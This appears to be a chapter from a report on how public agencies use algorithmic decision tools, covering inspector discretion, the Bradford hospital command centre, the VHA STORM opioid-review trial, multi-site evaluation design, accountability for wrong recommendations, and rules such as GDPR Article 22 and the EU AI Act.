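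Inspectors were also 17 or 18 percentage points less likely, depending on the version, to carry out an audit the algorithm had chosen. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect audits that were never done rather than the quality of the list. But Bachas and colleagues calculate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they attribute the result to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

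Restaurant inspectors in a large American city showed a similar reluctance, though they had less reason for it. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot there, and a related working paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues gives the details. In February and March 2016, inspectors listed the restaurants they intended to visit, in order. The city added restaurants chosen by two algorithms. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors received all the names in random order. The city told them that it had used data to add restaurants but did not mention an algorithm.

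The city scores violations by severity, from one point for a building defect to five for a serious risk such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those the algorithms ranked highly averaged about 5 points more, equivalent to one extra serious violation. The simple average did almost as well as the more sophisticated model, though the pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

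Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27% to 29% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly. They most often said this was because the list ignored distance, but an unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants they chose were also not significantly more overdue for inspection, more popular or prone to more serious violations. Inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb, for example that older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants are dirtier. The restaurants they prioritized had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

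The selective labels problem affects this comparison, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. If they visited only those suggested restaurants that looked worst to them, the results overstate the algorithms' performance. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings, but inspectors could also have judged restaurants from the street. The city had also asked inspectors for the order in which they planned to work, which is not quite the same as asking where they expected to find violations.

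Other cities reported similar difficulties. All 29 inspection departments interviewed for the working paper let inspectors decide which businesses to prioritize. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them. Managers defended this freedom with examples of local knowledge, such as knowing to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium just before the season starts. Inspectors could well choose businesses better by using such knowledge than by relying on an average of past violations, but the pilot found little evidence that this was why they departed from the list.

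### A hospital command centre in Bradford

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre in 2019 to manage the movement of patients. Staff sit in one room facing a wall of screens, where software updates information from across the hospital about every three minutes. The software also raises alerts, for instance when a patient has not moved to a clean bed 30 minutes after it was reserved. Staff then decide what to do, often by phoning the ward or walking there.

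*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) compared Bradford with a hospital in nearby Huddersfield. The researchers interviewed or observed 36 staff and spent 72 hours watching the centre at work. Staff said it gave them better control of the hospital and a single place to take problems that involved several departments. But the researchers found no significant change in the measured outcomes that they could attribute to the centre.

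*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) estimates that mortality among emergency patients fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points in Bradford, depending on the phase of the programme, and by 1.3 to 3.1 points in Huddersfield. These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model, since Bradford's mortality rate was only 1.5% in the first six months of the study and couldn't literally have fallen by 2.5 points. Readmissions fell in Bradford and rose in Huddersfield, but Bradford's fall began with a wider programme to improve patient flow, ten months before the first screens went live. The researchers found no significant effect on patient safety from the technology alone.

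The evaluation found no conclusive evidence of better patient flow, but it could have missed a modest benefit. The pandemic arrived within months of the centre's launch and disrupted both hospitals. Huddersfield's managers had also visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre, so the comparison was partly between two versions of the same idea. England's care regulator was more positive. It credited the centre with shorter stays and less pressure on staff, according to Healthcare Management's *Trust with Europe's first hospital digital command centre praised by CQC*.

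The centre did change relations between managers and wards. If a ward refused a patient because its current patients were too sick, centre staff could check the ward's clinical deterioration scores and reply that only one patient had a high score. One leader described asking in such cases whether patients instead needed a lot of personal care, which would call for a healthcare assistant rather than another nurse. This can get the right help to a ward faster, but it requires the nurse in charge to defend a judgement that colleagues would previously have accepted.

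Front-line staff said they felt monitored, and some resented the centre for intervening in problems they considered their own. One clinical staff member recalled going to the emergency department to ask about patients who had waited two and a half hours without a plan, and upsetting everyone by "stepping on their toes".

Interviewees suggested that some wards delayed updating their records because the centre would quickly fill any bed that appeared to be free. The delay gave the ward some time but made the screens less accurate for everyone else. At one meeting, a senior clinician found 24 patients whose expected discharge date had passed and 62 with no date, so the display of available capacity could not be right. Staff in the centre regularly phoned wards for figures that the software was supposed to supply.

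### New roles for Rotterdam's work coaches

In Bradford, some decisions moved from wards to the centre, whereas a dashboard in Rotterdam's employment service moved work from managers to front-line staff. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, draws on 34 interviews with work coaches, quality officers and team managers in autumn 2021, soon after the city introduced the dashboard. It shows coaches their whole caseload, including which clients have no CV or plan on file and which they have not contacted recently. Coaches can also filter clients for a vacancy, for example by who has a driving licence.

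Team managers had kept an overview of cases and set priorities, but the city now expected coaches to do this for their own clients. Kersing describes a shift from "client coach", whose main task is personal contact, to "caseload manager", who plans and tracks a group of clients. Coaches who already liked to work systematically found the dashboard useful. Others felt that it took time away from clients, and teams working with refugees or former prisoners adopted it late or not at all.

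Coaches had about 120 clients each and thought 80 was manageable. They estimated that dashboard-related administration took 70% to 80% of their time. These are impressions from the first months of a new system, during the pandemic, but coaches also described specific changes in how they worked. Managers circulated a weekly list of missing data, and one coach used the first meeting with each new client to fill in the required fields and left the client's needs for the second.

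Coaches did this without any instruction on the dashboard, and they could still decide how to help each client. Their discretion shrank because they spent time on records that managers could check instead of on clients.

### When local knowledge beats optimization

Managers and inspectors have an advantage when they know something that affects the result and the software does not take it into account. Senegal's tax inspectors apparently knew things about firms that were not in the available data. The American restaurant inspectors had less opportunity to gain such knowledge, because they changed neighbourhoods every two years and completed only about 40% of the inspections they were supposed to do, while the city had years of records on the same restaurants. As with the bail judges, the chance to learn about a case did not guarantee good use of the information.

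*Discretion vs. Algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2023) describes an experiment in which Senegal's government built a property tax register using methods that gave officials more discretion in some neighbourhoods than in others. The researchers compared the resulting values with those of licensed assessors. A later paper on the project, *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), attributes officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners, and calls algorithms promising. An official valuing houses on an unfamiliar street has little basis for estimating what each would sell for, whereas an inspector may learn a good deal about a firm by dealing with it for years.

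Software has a clearer advantage when a decision depends on many units at once. A ward sister knows which of her patients are ready to leave but not how many people are waiting in the emergency department, and no team leader can compare thousands of possible schedules. But central planning needs accurate information from the people whose discretion it reduces. If a ward expects to lose control of a bed as soon as it reports the bed empty, it may delay the report, and better software will not solve that problem. The hospital could instead guarantee the ward a short interval before the next patient arrives, so that staff have less reason to delay.

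The results also depend on what the algorithm optimizes. The trial in Peru compared managers with a system that assigned cases to analysts largely at random, so it does not show that managers would allocate cases better than software designed to match cases to analysts. OEFA could add to the algorithm each analyst's experience and the time they usually take on different kinds of case. New analysts would have no such record at first, and always giving the hardest cases to veterans would leave newcomers with less chance to learn.

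The agency could also let the algorithm draft the lists and managers propose swaps. To test whether the swaps help, it could carry out a random half of them and compare how many of the cases involved finish on time.

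## Whether results hold across many sites

The Peruvian trial covered one agency, and most of the other evidence on these systems comes from a single county, city or court. A study of one site can show that a tool helped there, but without other sites for comparison it can't show how much the benefit depended on that site's staff, records or managers. With many sites, researchers can measure both the average effect and how much it varies. They can also assign whole sites to use a tool or not, so that staff don't apply what they learn from the tool to the comparison cases.

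The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital system for former members of the armed forces, ran a study of this kind at all 140 of its medical centres.

### Case reviews for patients on opioids

VHA's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) predicts how likely a patient with an opioid prescription is to have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. It uses medical records, including earlier overdoses, prescriptions and diagnoses of mental illness or addiction. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes a dashboard, updated every night, that shows clinicians the predicted risk as a percentage and as a label from "low" to "very high". The dashboard also lists the patient's risk factors, upcoming appointments and safety measures, such as a naloxone kit for reversing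 overdoses.

In March 2018 VHA ordered every medical centre to review all patients labelled "very high". A team with expertise in areas such as pain and addiction had to examine each patient's risks and treatment and record the result. The order left the team to decide what, if anything, to change.

At first the label applied to patients with a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% nationally. VHA later lowered the threshold to 6.09%, which took in the top 5%. It did this at a randomly chosen half of the centres in February 2019 and at the rest in August 2019. The change happened inside the software, and hospitals were not meant to know which group they were in. The trial followed patients between the two thresholds, since those in the top 1% qualified for a review throughout.

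Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Every site starts under the old policy, and randomly chosen groups switch at set dates until all of them have the new one. It suits an agency that plans to introduce a policy everywhere but can't do it all at once. Its weakness is that data on the new policy come from later dates, on average, than data on the old one. The invented figures below show deaths per 100 patients when the new policy prevents one death per 100 but the underlying death rate rises by one per 100 each period.

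| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that switch early | 6 (old policy) | 6 (new policy) | 7 (new policy) |
| Hospitals that switch late | 6 (old policy) | 7 (old policy) | 7 (new policy) |

The average is 6.3 deaths under the old policy and 6.7 under the new one, so a simple comparison makes a helpful policy look harmful. The analysis therefore has to adjust for the date. Comparing the two groups within the second period gives the right answer. The third period helps only if the policy's effect stays the same over time, because by then no hospital is still under the old policy.

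The STORM trial included 44,042 patients and followed each for up to 127 days.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 |
| Received a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had a recorded serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

After adjusting for month, hospital and patient characteristics, the researchers found 22% lower odds of death under the new threshold, with a margin of error from 6% to 35%. They found no significant change in serious adverse events, which included overdoses, falls and suicide-related events.

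Those events were the trial's primary outcome. Mortality was an exploratory outcome that the researchers added after the trial had begun, so the finding deserves less confidence than one they had planned to test. It also depends on the adjustment, because the raw death rates are nearly the same. As the invented example shows, raw rates can be nearly the same even when a policy works. But the two groups of hospitals had different thresholds for only six months, so the result depends a good deal on whether the statistical model accounts for trends correctly.

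Mortality has the advantage of being recorded more completely than the primary outcome. VHA's records include nearly every death, but they include an overdose or a fall only if VHA staff learn of it. A review may prompt staff to ask about overdoses and falls and record more of them, which could hide a real decrease in how often they occur.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A 22% reduction in the odds would lower deaths from 6.7 to about 5.3 per 100 patients. Only about 26 more patients in every 100 received a review, so reviews alone would have had to prevent 5.5 deaths per 100 patients reviewed, or four fifths of the average death rate. Teams may have chosen patients at much higher risk than the rest, or the label itself may have changed how other clinicians treated people. At the cautious end of the margin of error, reviews would have needed to prevent only about 1.5 deaths per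 100 patients reviewed, which is more plausible.

In the trial, VHA varied which patients received the "very high" label and the compulsory review that came with it, but hospitals had the dashboard and its predictions under both thresholds. The results are therefore evidence about extending compulsory review to more patients. They don't show whether STORM chose those patients better than a simpler rule would have.

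### Different results for different patients

Two later analyses of the same trial suggest opposite conclusions. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,685 long-term opioid users. Under the mandate, they were 11 percentage points less likely to have their opioids stopped and 3.3 points less likely to die.

The other analysis covered 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher at hospitals with the lower threshold. Among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were almost six times as high. In a commentary, the physician Darius Rastegar suggested that doctors may have withdrawn opioids too quickly, or that hospitals lacked the resources to support newly diagnosed patients.

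Together, the two analyses suggest that a review prevents deaths when it leads to more careful treatment and causes them when it leads doctors to cut off a patient's supply. This hypothesis is reasonable, but randomization protects the second analysis less well from bias, because reviews can affect who receives a diagnosis. If reviews led doctors to diagnose addiction in sicker patients they would otherwise have missed, the death rate among diagnosed patients would rise even if the reviews harmed nobody. The comparison of patients whose prescriptions ended has the same problem, because a review might cause a prescription to end.

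For an agency that plans to copy the programme, this disagreement matters more than the average result. A hospital could get the benefits of a review with few of the harms if it has a good addiction clinic, but might not otherwise.

### The threat of extra oversight

VHA also randomized whether centres faced a consequence for completing too few reviews. Half the centres received a notice that only required the reviews. The notice to the other half added that a centre that had completed fewer than 97% of its reviews after six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and closer supervision from the national office.

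*Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM)* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found no relationship between the type of notice centres received and opioid-related adverse events or deaths. The researchers had expected the notice threatening oversight to save lives. Patients at the centres that received it were significantly less likely to receive a review.

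In *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020) surveyed the staff responsible for the policy and matched their answers to review rates at 89 centres. The rates covered July to September 2018, when only the top 1% of patients needed a review. The median centre with the tougher notice, which threatened oversight, completed 71% of its reviews, compared with 78% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. But only 11% of the centres with the tougher notice met the 97% target, compared with 30% of the others.

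That last comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because it amounts to roughly five centres against 13. The median centre had 18 patients to review and had to review all of them to meet the target, since missing one would have left it at 94%. A single patient moving away could therefore make a centre miss the target.

Rogal and colleagues offer several explanations. They may have measured the rates too early, or the two notices may have been too similar to matter. Some regional managers also imposed their own oversight on every centre in their region, including those that had received the milder notice. These explanations could account for why the threat had no effect, but not why the threatened centres did worse. Rogal and colleagues suggest those centres did worse because a threat may weaken people's own motivation to do the work. Minegishi and colleagues also found fewer reviews under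 the tougher notice, so this possibility is worth taking seriously, although neither study tested motivation.

The survey also asked about 68 things a centre might have done to get reviews completed. After adjustment, four were significantly associated with higher completion: monitoring progress and adjusting, adapting the process to local needs, holding an initial training session, and meeting regularly to share lessons. With 68 tests at the usual 5% level, chance would produce three or four such links. Training that centres received before the policy began is a more plausible influence. Completion rates were 40% higher where pharmacists had given more one-to-one sessions on pain and opioid safety, though this may partly reflect centres' existing interest in the subject.

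In the two randomizations, making reviews compulsory for more patients increased the number of reviews about sevenfold, while threatening to enforce the requirement had no additional effect.

### How the programme runs today

By January 2022, review was mandatory for the top 5% everywhere, according to *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The expansion had been difficult for hospitals because they had to handle more reviews and coordinate more of each patient's clinicians. Who started a review still varied by site. An undated newsletter from the Department of Veterans Affairs, VHA's parent department, also says hospital teams must review all patients whom STORM rates as very high risk.

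STORM remains in use. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the department's 2025 AI inventory lists the tool and associates its use with a 22% decrease in mortality. That description does not mention that adverse events were unchanged and raw death rates were similar. It also credits the tool with the decrease, but the trial estimated the effect of a wider review mandate on patients between the top 1% and the top 5%.

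Inspections suggest that use is still uneven. After a whistleblower's complaint, investigators visited the Oklahoma City centre in October 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Report to the Office of Special Counsel* (2026) concludes that primary care staff there did not know enough about the opioid data tools available to them and sometimes failed to do required monitoring. The investigators found no harm to patients from the centre's prescribing, and the centre had greatly reduced its use of opioids.

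National figures on reviews are less reliable than they look. *VA Can Enhance Reporting of Its Progress to Reduce Drug Overdose Deaths* (2024), a memorandum from the VA's inspector general, examined the share of patients who received a case review after a nonfatal overdose. VHA had reported 79.1% for the 2023 financial year, against a target of 60%, but the figure left out an unknown number of overdoses treated at hospitals outside VHA. If those patients were less likely to receive a review, the true share was lower. The official in charge of the data could not say whether VHA had met its target.

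### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin's schools

Public schools across Wisconsin receive predictions of which students are at risk of not graduating, so that staff can offer help early. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated this system with nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the evidence could not rule out that it had no effect.

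They also questioned whether schools needed individual predictions at all, arguing that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only facts about students' surroundings, such as their school and district.

Suppose two schools have 100 students each. Without help, 30 students will drop out of the first and five out of the second, and the state can afford to help 100 students. If it helps everyone at the first school, it reaches 30 of the 35 future dropouts. Individual risk scores might let it do slightly better. For example, it could replace ten low-risk students at the first school, one of whom would drop out, with ten high-risk students at the second, two of whom would. It would then reach 31.

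The same example shows how a statewide figure can exaggerate how useful a score is to a teacher. If the software gave every student their school's dropout rate as a score, it would rank a randomly chosen dropout above a randomly chosen graduate about 72 times in 100, counting ties as half. Within either school it would do no better than chance, so a teacher could not use it to tell which students in the class needed help. Developers of any tool used at many sites should therefore report how well it ranks cases within each site as well as across all of them.

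### Why the same tool works differently in different places

One reason is the local base rate, which is how common the outcome is at a site. If a tool's error rates are the same everywhere, a larger share of its alarms will be false where serious cases are rarer, as calculated earlier. A national threshold also creates different amounts of work at different sites. Suppose two hospitals each have 2,000 patients on opioids and enough staff for 40 reviews. If the threshold flags 100 patients at the first and 40 at the second, the second can review all its flagged patients, but the first must leave out 60. If every review is equally useful, the two hospitals do the same amount of good, but a flagged patient's chance of a review depends on where they live.

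Data quality also varies. STORM counts an earlier overdose as a risk factor, but VHA's records do not reliably include overdoses treated elsewhere. A veteran who lives far from a VHA hospital and goes to the nearest emergency department may therefore appear to be at lower risk than one treated at a VHA hospital for the same kind of overdose. A tool may also be less accurate when used on a new population. AHRQ reports that VHA and the Department of Defense tested a matching model on serving members of the armed forces before adapting the dashboard for them. Such checks are not routine. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, researchers have validated few of the many systems proposed for estimating overdose risk.

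Flagging a patient is useful only if someone can act on the flag. In 2019 only 68% of VHA's main facilities had a fully designated pain management team, 28% had a partial one and 4% had none. Late that year, after the threshold had fallen everywhere, half of the patients at very high risk had received a team review. Money may not have been the main obstacle, since VA OIG found that the programme responsible for pain management and opioid safety at VHA's hospitals returned about $126.7 million unspent in the 2022 and 2023 financial years.

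Finally, sites differ in what staff must do. A hospital that must review every flagged patient uses the tool differently from one where doctors can choose whether to check the dashboard, even if both have the same software. Some of VHA's regional managers added their own requirements to the national policy, so the rules varied by region.

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, argue that agencies should check such conditions before they introduce a system. Their framework covers five:

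- Approvals and daily work: someone has the authority to approve the system, and it fits the way staff work and the service's calendar.
- Data: the agency can lawfully obtain enough data from the people on whom it will use the system.
- Human oversight: qualified staff can review the results, override them and refer people to help.
- Money: a budget exists for running and updating the system after the pilot ends.
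- Law: the agency has settled questions of consent, privacy and how people can contest a result.

These conditions come from two projects in a large national school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, to find those who might need a health check. The developers collected their first data and built an early model within two months. Arranging access to more schools took over six months longer, and the system had reached only about a dozen schools when the paper was written. The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud, to find those at risk of falling behind. The team had started with a different project but abandoned it because the necessary data did not exist. Before any wider use, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's score, a process for referring children to specialists and rules to prevent stigmatizing labels.

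After checking the five conditions, an agency can decide to stop, run a limited pilot or expand. Legara and colleagues set no pass mark, because a lack of legal authority might rule out a project, while a shortage of trained staff might only keep it small.

The framework is a sensible checklist, but the evidence for it is thin. Both projects stalled, so there is no successful rollout to compare them with. Legara and colleagues call each of the five conditions independently necessary, which two cases can't establish. They also say, however, that other teams must test the framework elsewhere before anyone recommends it for general use. The veterans' programme is a partial counterexample. VHA required reviews at all its hospitals when some had no pain team, and many more patients received a review. Waiting until every site was ready might have taken years. But the death rate among patients newly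 diagnosed with opioid use disorder illustrates the risk when a system finds people whom a site is not equipped to help.

### What a study of many sites should record

A simple way to separate the effect of a tool from the effect of a site is to treat the result at site *s* in month *t* as a sum:

result = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *d*ₛ × *T*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the site's usual level, *b*ₜ is the trend shared by all sites, *T*ₛₜ is 1 if the site has the tool that month and 0 if it does not, and *d*ₛ is the tool's effect at that site. If a tool prevents four injuries a month in one county and causes four in another, the average of *d*ₛ is zero, and reporting only the average would make the tool appear to do nothing.

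To estimate these quantities and explain why they differ, the evaluators need several kinds of record from every site.

| What to record | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Results for some time before the tool arrives | Differences between sites that already existed |
| Every score, including those staff did not see, with the threshold and software version in force | Sites using different versions of the tool without anyone noticing |
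| Which flags staff acted on, how and when | Mistaking a tool that staff ignored for one that failed |
| Staff, services and local rules before the launch | Crediting the tool with the work of a well-staffed site |
| Outcomes from an independent source, such as a death register | Differences in how carefully sites keep records |
| Other changes made at the same time | Crediting the tool with the effect of another policy |

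The number of sites often matters more than the number of people. Patients at one hospital share its doctors and habits, so each additional patient there adds less information than a patient at another hospital would. If each of *k* sites has *m* people, and a share *r* of the variation in results lies between sites, a trial that assigns each site once is about as informative as one with *k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) unrelated people. The planners of the STORM trial expected 140 centres with an average of 352 patients each and assumed that *r* was 0.01. With those figures, the formula gives 49,280 patients about as much information as 10,900 unrelated patients. A stepped-wedge trial loses less information because each centre also serves as its own comparison. An agency that introduces a tool in one county and compares it with one neighbouring county has a sample of two sites, regardless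 of how many families live there.

Even with 140 sites, evaluators may not be able to tell which ones benefited. Each VHA centre changed its threshold only once, so a drop in deaths at a particular centre could be due to the new threshold or to a new head of psychiatry who arrived the same month. Averaging across centres tends to cancel out such coincidences, but they can still distort the estimate for a single centre. To measure *d*ₛ well, evaluators would have to randomize cases within each site, as the Colorado county did with households, and repeat this at many sites.

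Researchers could check whether a recommendation tool helped more at sites with, say, more staff. A difference would not prove that hiring staff would increase the benefit, because well-staffed sites may also be better managed. An agency with money for extra reviewers could test this by choosing at random which sites receive them first.

Researchers could not use these records to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the action that follows it. They would need a study with three groups of hospitals. The first group would review the patients whom the software ranks highest, the second would review the same number of patients chosen by a simple rule, such as a high opioid dose or a recent overdose, and the third would carry on as before. If both kinds of review saved the same number of lives, hospitals could keep the reviews and stop using the software.

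## Who answers when a recommendation is wrong

Although a trial across many hospitals can show how often a tool does harm, a family wronged by a county needs somebody to explain the decision in its case and, if possible, correct it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens divides accountability into three stages. First, an actor, such as an official or agency, has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament or manager. The forum can then ask questions and, finally, pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to prosecution.

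By this definition, publishing a risk model's code does not make anyone accountable for the model, because nobody has to answer questions about the code. Consulting residents before adopting a tool does not create accountability either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

Those who hold public institutions to account often struggle to work out whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people handle a policy before it takes effect, and those who shaped it have often left by the time it fails. Software adds more people to the process, including some outside the agency.

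### One missed child

In an invented case, a teacher tells a county hotline that a seven-year-old often comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes, and mentions that the family moved to the county in the spring. The county has almost no records on the family, so the tool gives a low score and recommends dismissing the report. The screener accepts the recommendation. Six weeks later the child is in hospital with a broken arm, and it turns out the previous county had investigated the family three times.

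| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model reads only this county's records, so it underrates families who have just arrived | Show a warning, or no score, when records are short |
| Agency leaders | The threshold would leave some serious cases unflagged | The threshold, the staffing, or an agreement to share records with other counties |
| Supervisor | Screeners had a few minutes per call, and only overrides came up for approval | Check a sample of the dismissals that screeners had accepted |
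| Screener | This family had recently moved | Phone the previous county, or override |

The vendor knew that the tool reads only local records but did not know about this family. The screener knew about the family, so how much blame the screener deserves depends largely on whether anyone had explained the tool's limitation.

A child can also come to harm without anyone having made a mistake. In the earlier example, about 2% of the reports left unflagged at the middle threshold were serious. If this report had been an ordinary unflagged one, dismissing it would have been reasonable, and the people to question would be the leaders who chose the threshold.

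Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who should answer. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, which suits a family seeking compensation because they do not have to prove which employee was at fault. It can start with the person at the top, who then questions subordinates. It can hold any member responsible for what the organisation did, though Bovens thinks this is seldom fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate when sanctions are at stake, but it requires the most evidence.

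None of these reaches the vendor easily. A vendor usually answers to the agency under a contract that the family is not a party to. If the agency never asks how the model treats new arrivals, the family may have no way to make the vendor explain it.

### The moral crumple zone

The screener is the easiest person to blame because they made the final choice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

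One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Then a valve stuck open, and the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank. Acting on wrong information, the operators made the accident worse by switching off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

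Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

These are industrial and transport accidents, and errors in public offices tend to be less visible. Investigators can discover the stuck valve after a meltdown, but usually nobody investigates a wrongly dismissed report, so the official may escape blame altogether. The concept also applies only to people with limited control. If the screener's training had covered the missing records and there had been time to phone the previous county, it would be fair to hold the screener partly responsible.

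One reply to Elish is that someone who has lost a benefit needs a named official who must give reasons and can change the decision. If that official can blame the software, and the software's designers can say that the official decided, the citizen has nobody to challenge. Bovens's case for individual accountability supports this reply, because holding individuals accountable stops officials from hiding behind their organisation and does not put all the blame on their superiors.

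Elish's warning and this reply are compatible, because the person who explains a decision need not be the one punished for it. A county could require the screener's supervisor to explain and reconsider a dismissal, and leave sanctions to a later inquiry into everyone's part in it.

But the supervisor can explain the decision only if they have enough information about the tool. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a reviewer at the end of the process cannot answer for goals and trade-offs that others decided during design. That is a good reason to make the designers and leaders answer too. However, Santoro goes too far in citing Allegheny County's tool as an example of delegated authority, because the county's supervisors regularly override it.

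### When a score counts as a decision

The law often protects people better against decisions that a computer makes alone than against recommendations that an official approves. These are the main rules as they stood in December 2026:

| Rule | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing | In force |
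| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | The system is on a high-risk list, even if it only assists a decision | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Amends the UK's version of Article 22 |
| Memo M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | Deadline for safeguards passed in April 2026 |
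| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | A judge considers a risk score at sentencing | Precedent since 2016 |
| Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 (New Zealand) | The welfare ministry approves an automated system | Main provisions in force since July 2026 |

Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Public agencies mostly need an authorising law. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to put one's case and a right to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", although a recital, which is not binding by itself, recommends the same protections in every case.

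In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, had to decide what "solely" means. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

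The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

National Law Review reports that the CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would otherwise be a risk of circumventing Article 22. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

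The SCHUFA ruling concerned a private loan, but Article 22 also covers public bodies, so similar reasoning could apply to a welfare office, though it is less clear how often it would. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the outcome depended on a factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Polish job centres look similar, since staff accepted more than 96% of profiles. Kentucky's judges differ, having rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency, and many agencies will fall somewhere in between.

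In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company that produced it kept its method secret. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score but not how the company weighted them. The court relied instead on judges, who must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required the report containing the score to carry a warning that the method was secret and that no study had validated it for Wisconsin. An appeal court can examine a judge's written reasons, but a judge influenced by the score can still find other reasons for the same sentence.

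Organisations in the UK may now make most significant decisions about people by computer alone, as long as they tell those people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The 2025 Act requires any assessment of that involvement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but it sets no minimum review time or override rate. An official who approves a recommendation in ten seconds could therefore leave the citizen with less protection than a fully automated decision would, unless a court or regulator decides that the approval was not meaningful.

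### Duties that depend on classification

The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem because it covers listed uses even when a person makes the final decision. The list includes systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits, estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and allocating work according to people's behaviour or traits. A provider can exempt a tool that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not one that profiles people.

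Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. If Spain's VioGén counts as an AI system under the Act, this duty could conflict with the rule that police officers may raise its risk level but never lower it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Agencies must also tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

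Agencies do not yet have to meet these duties. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

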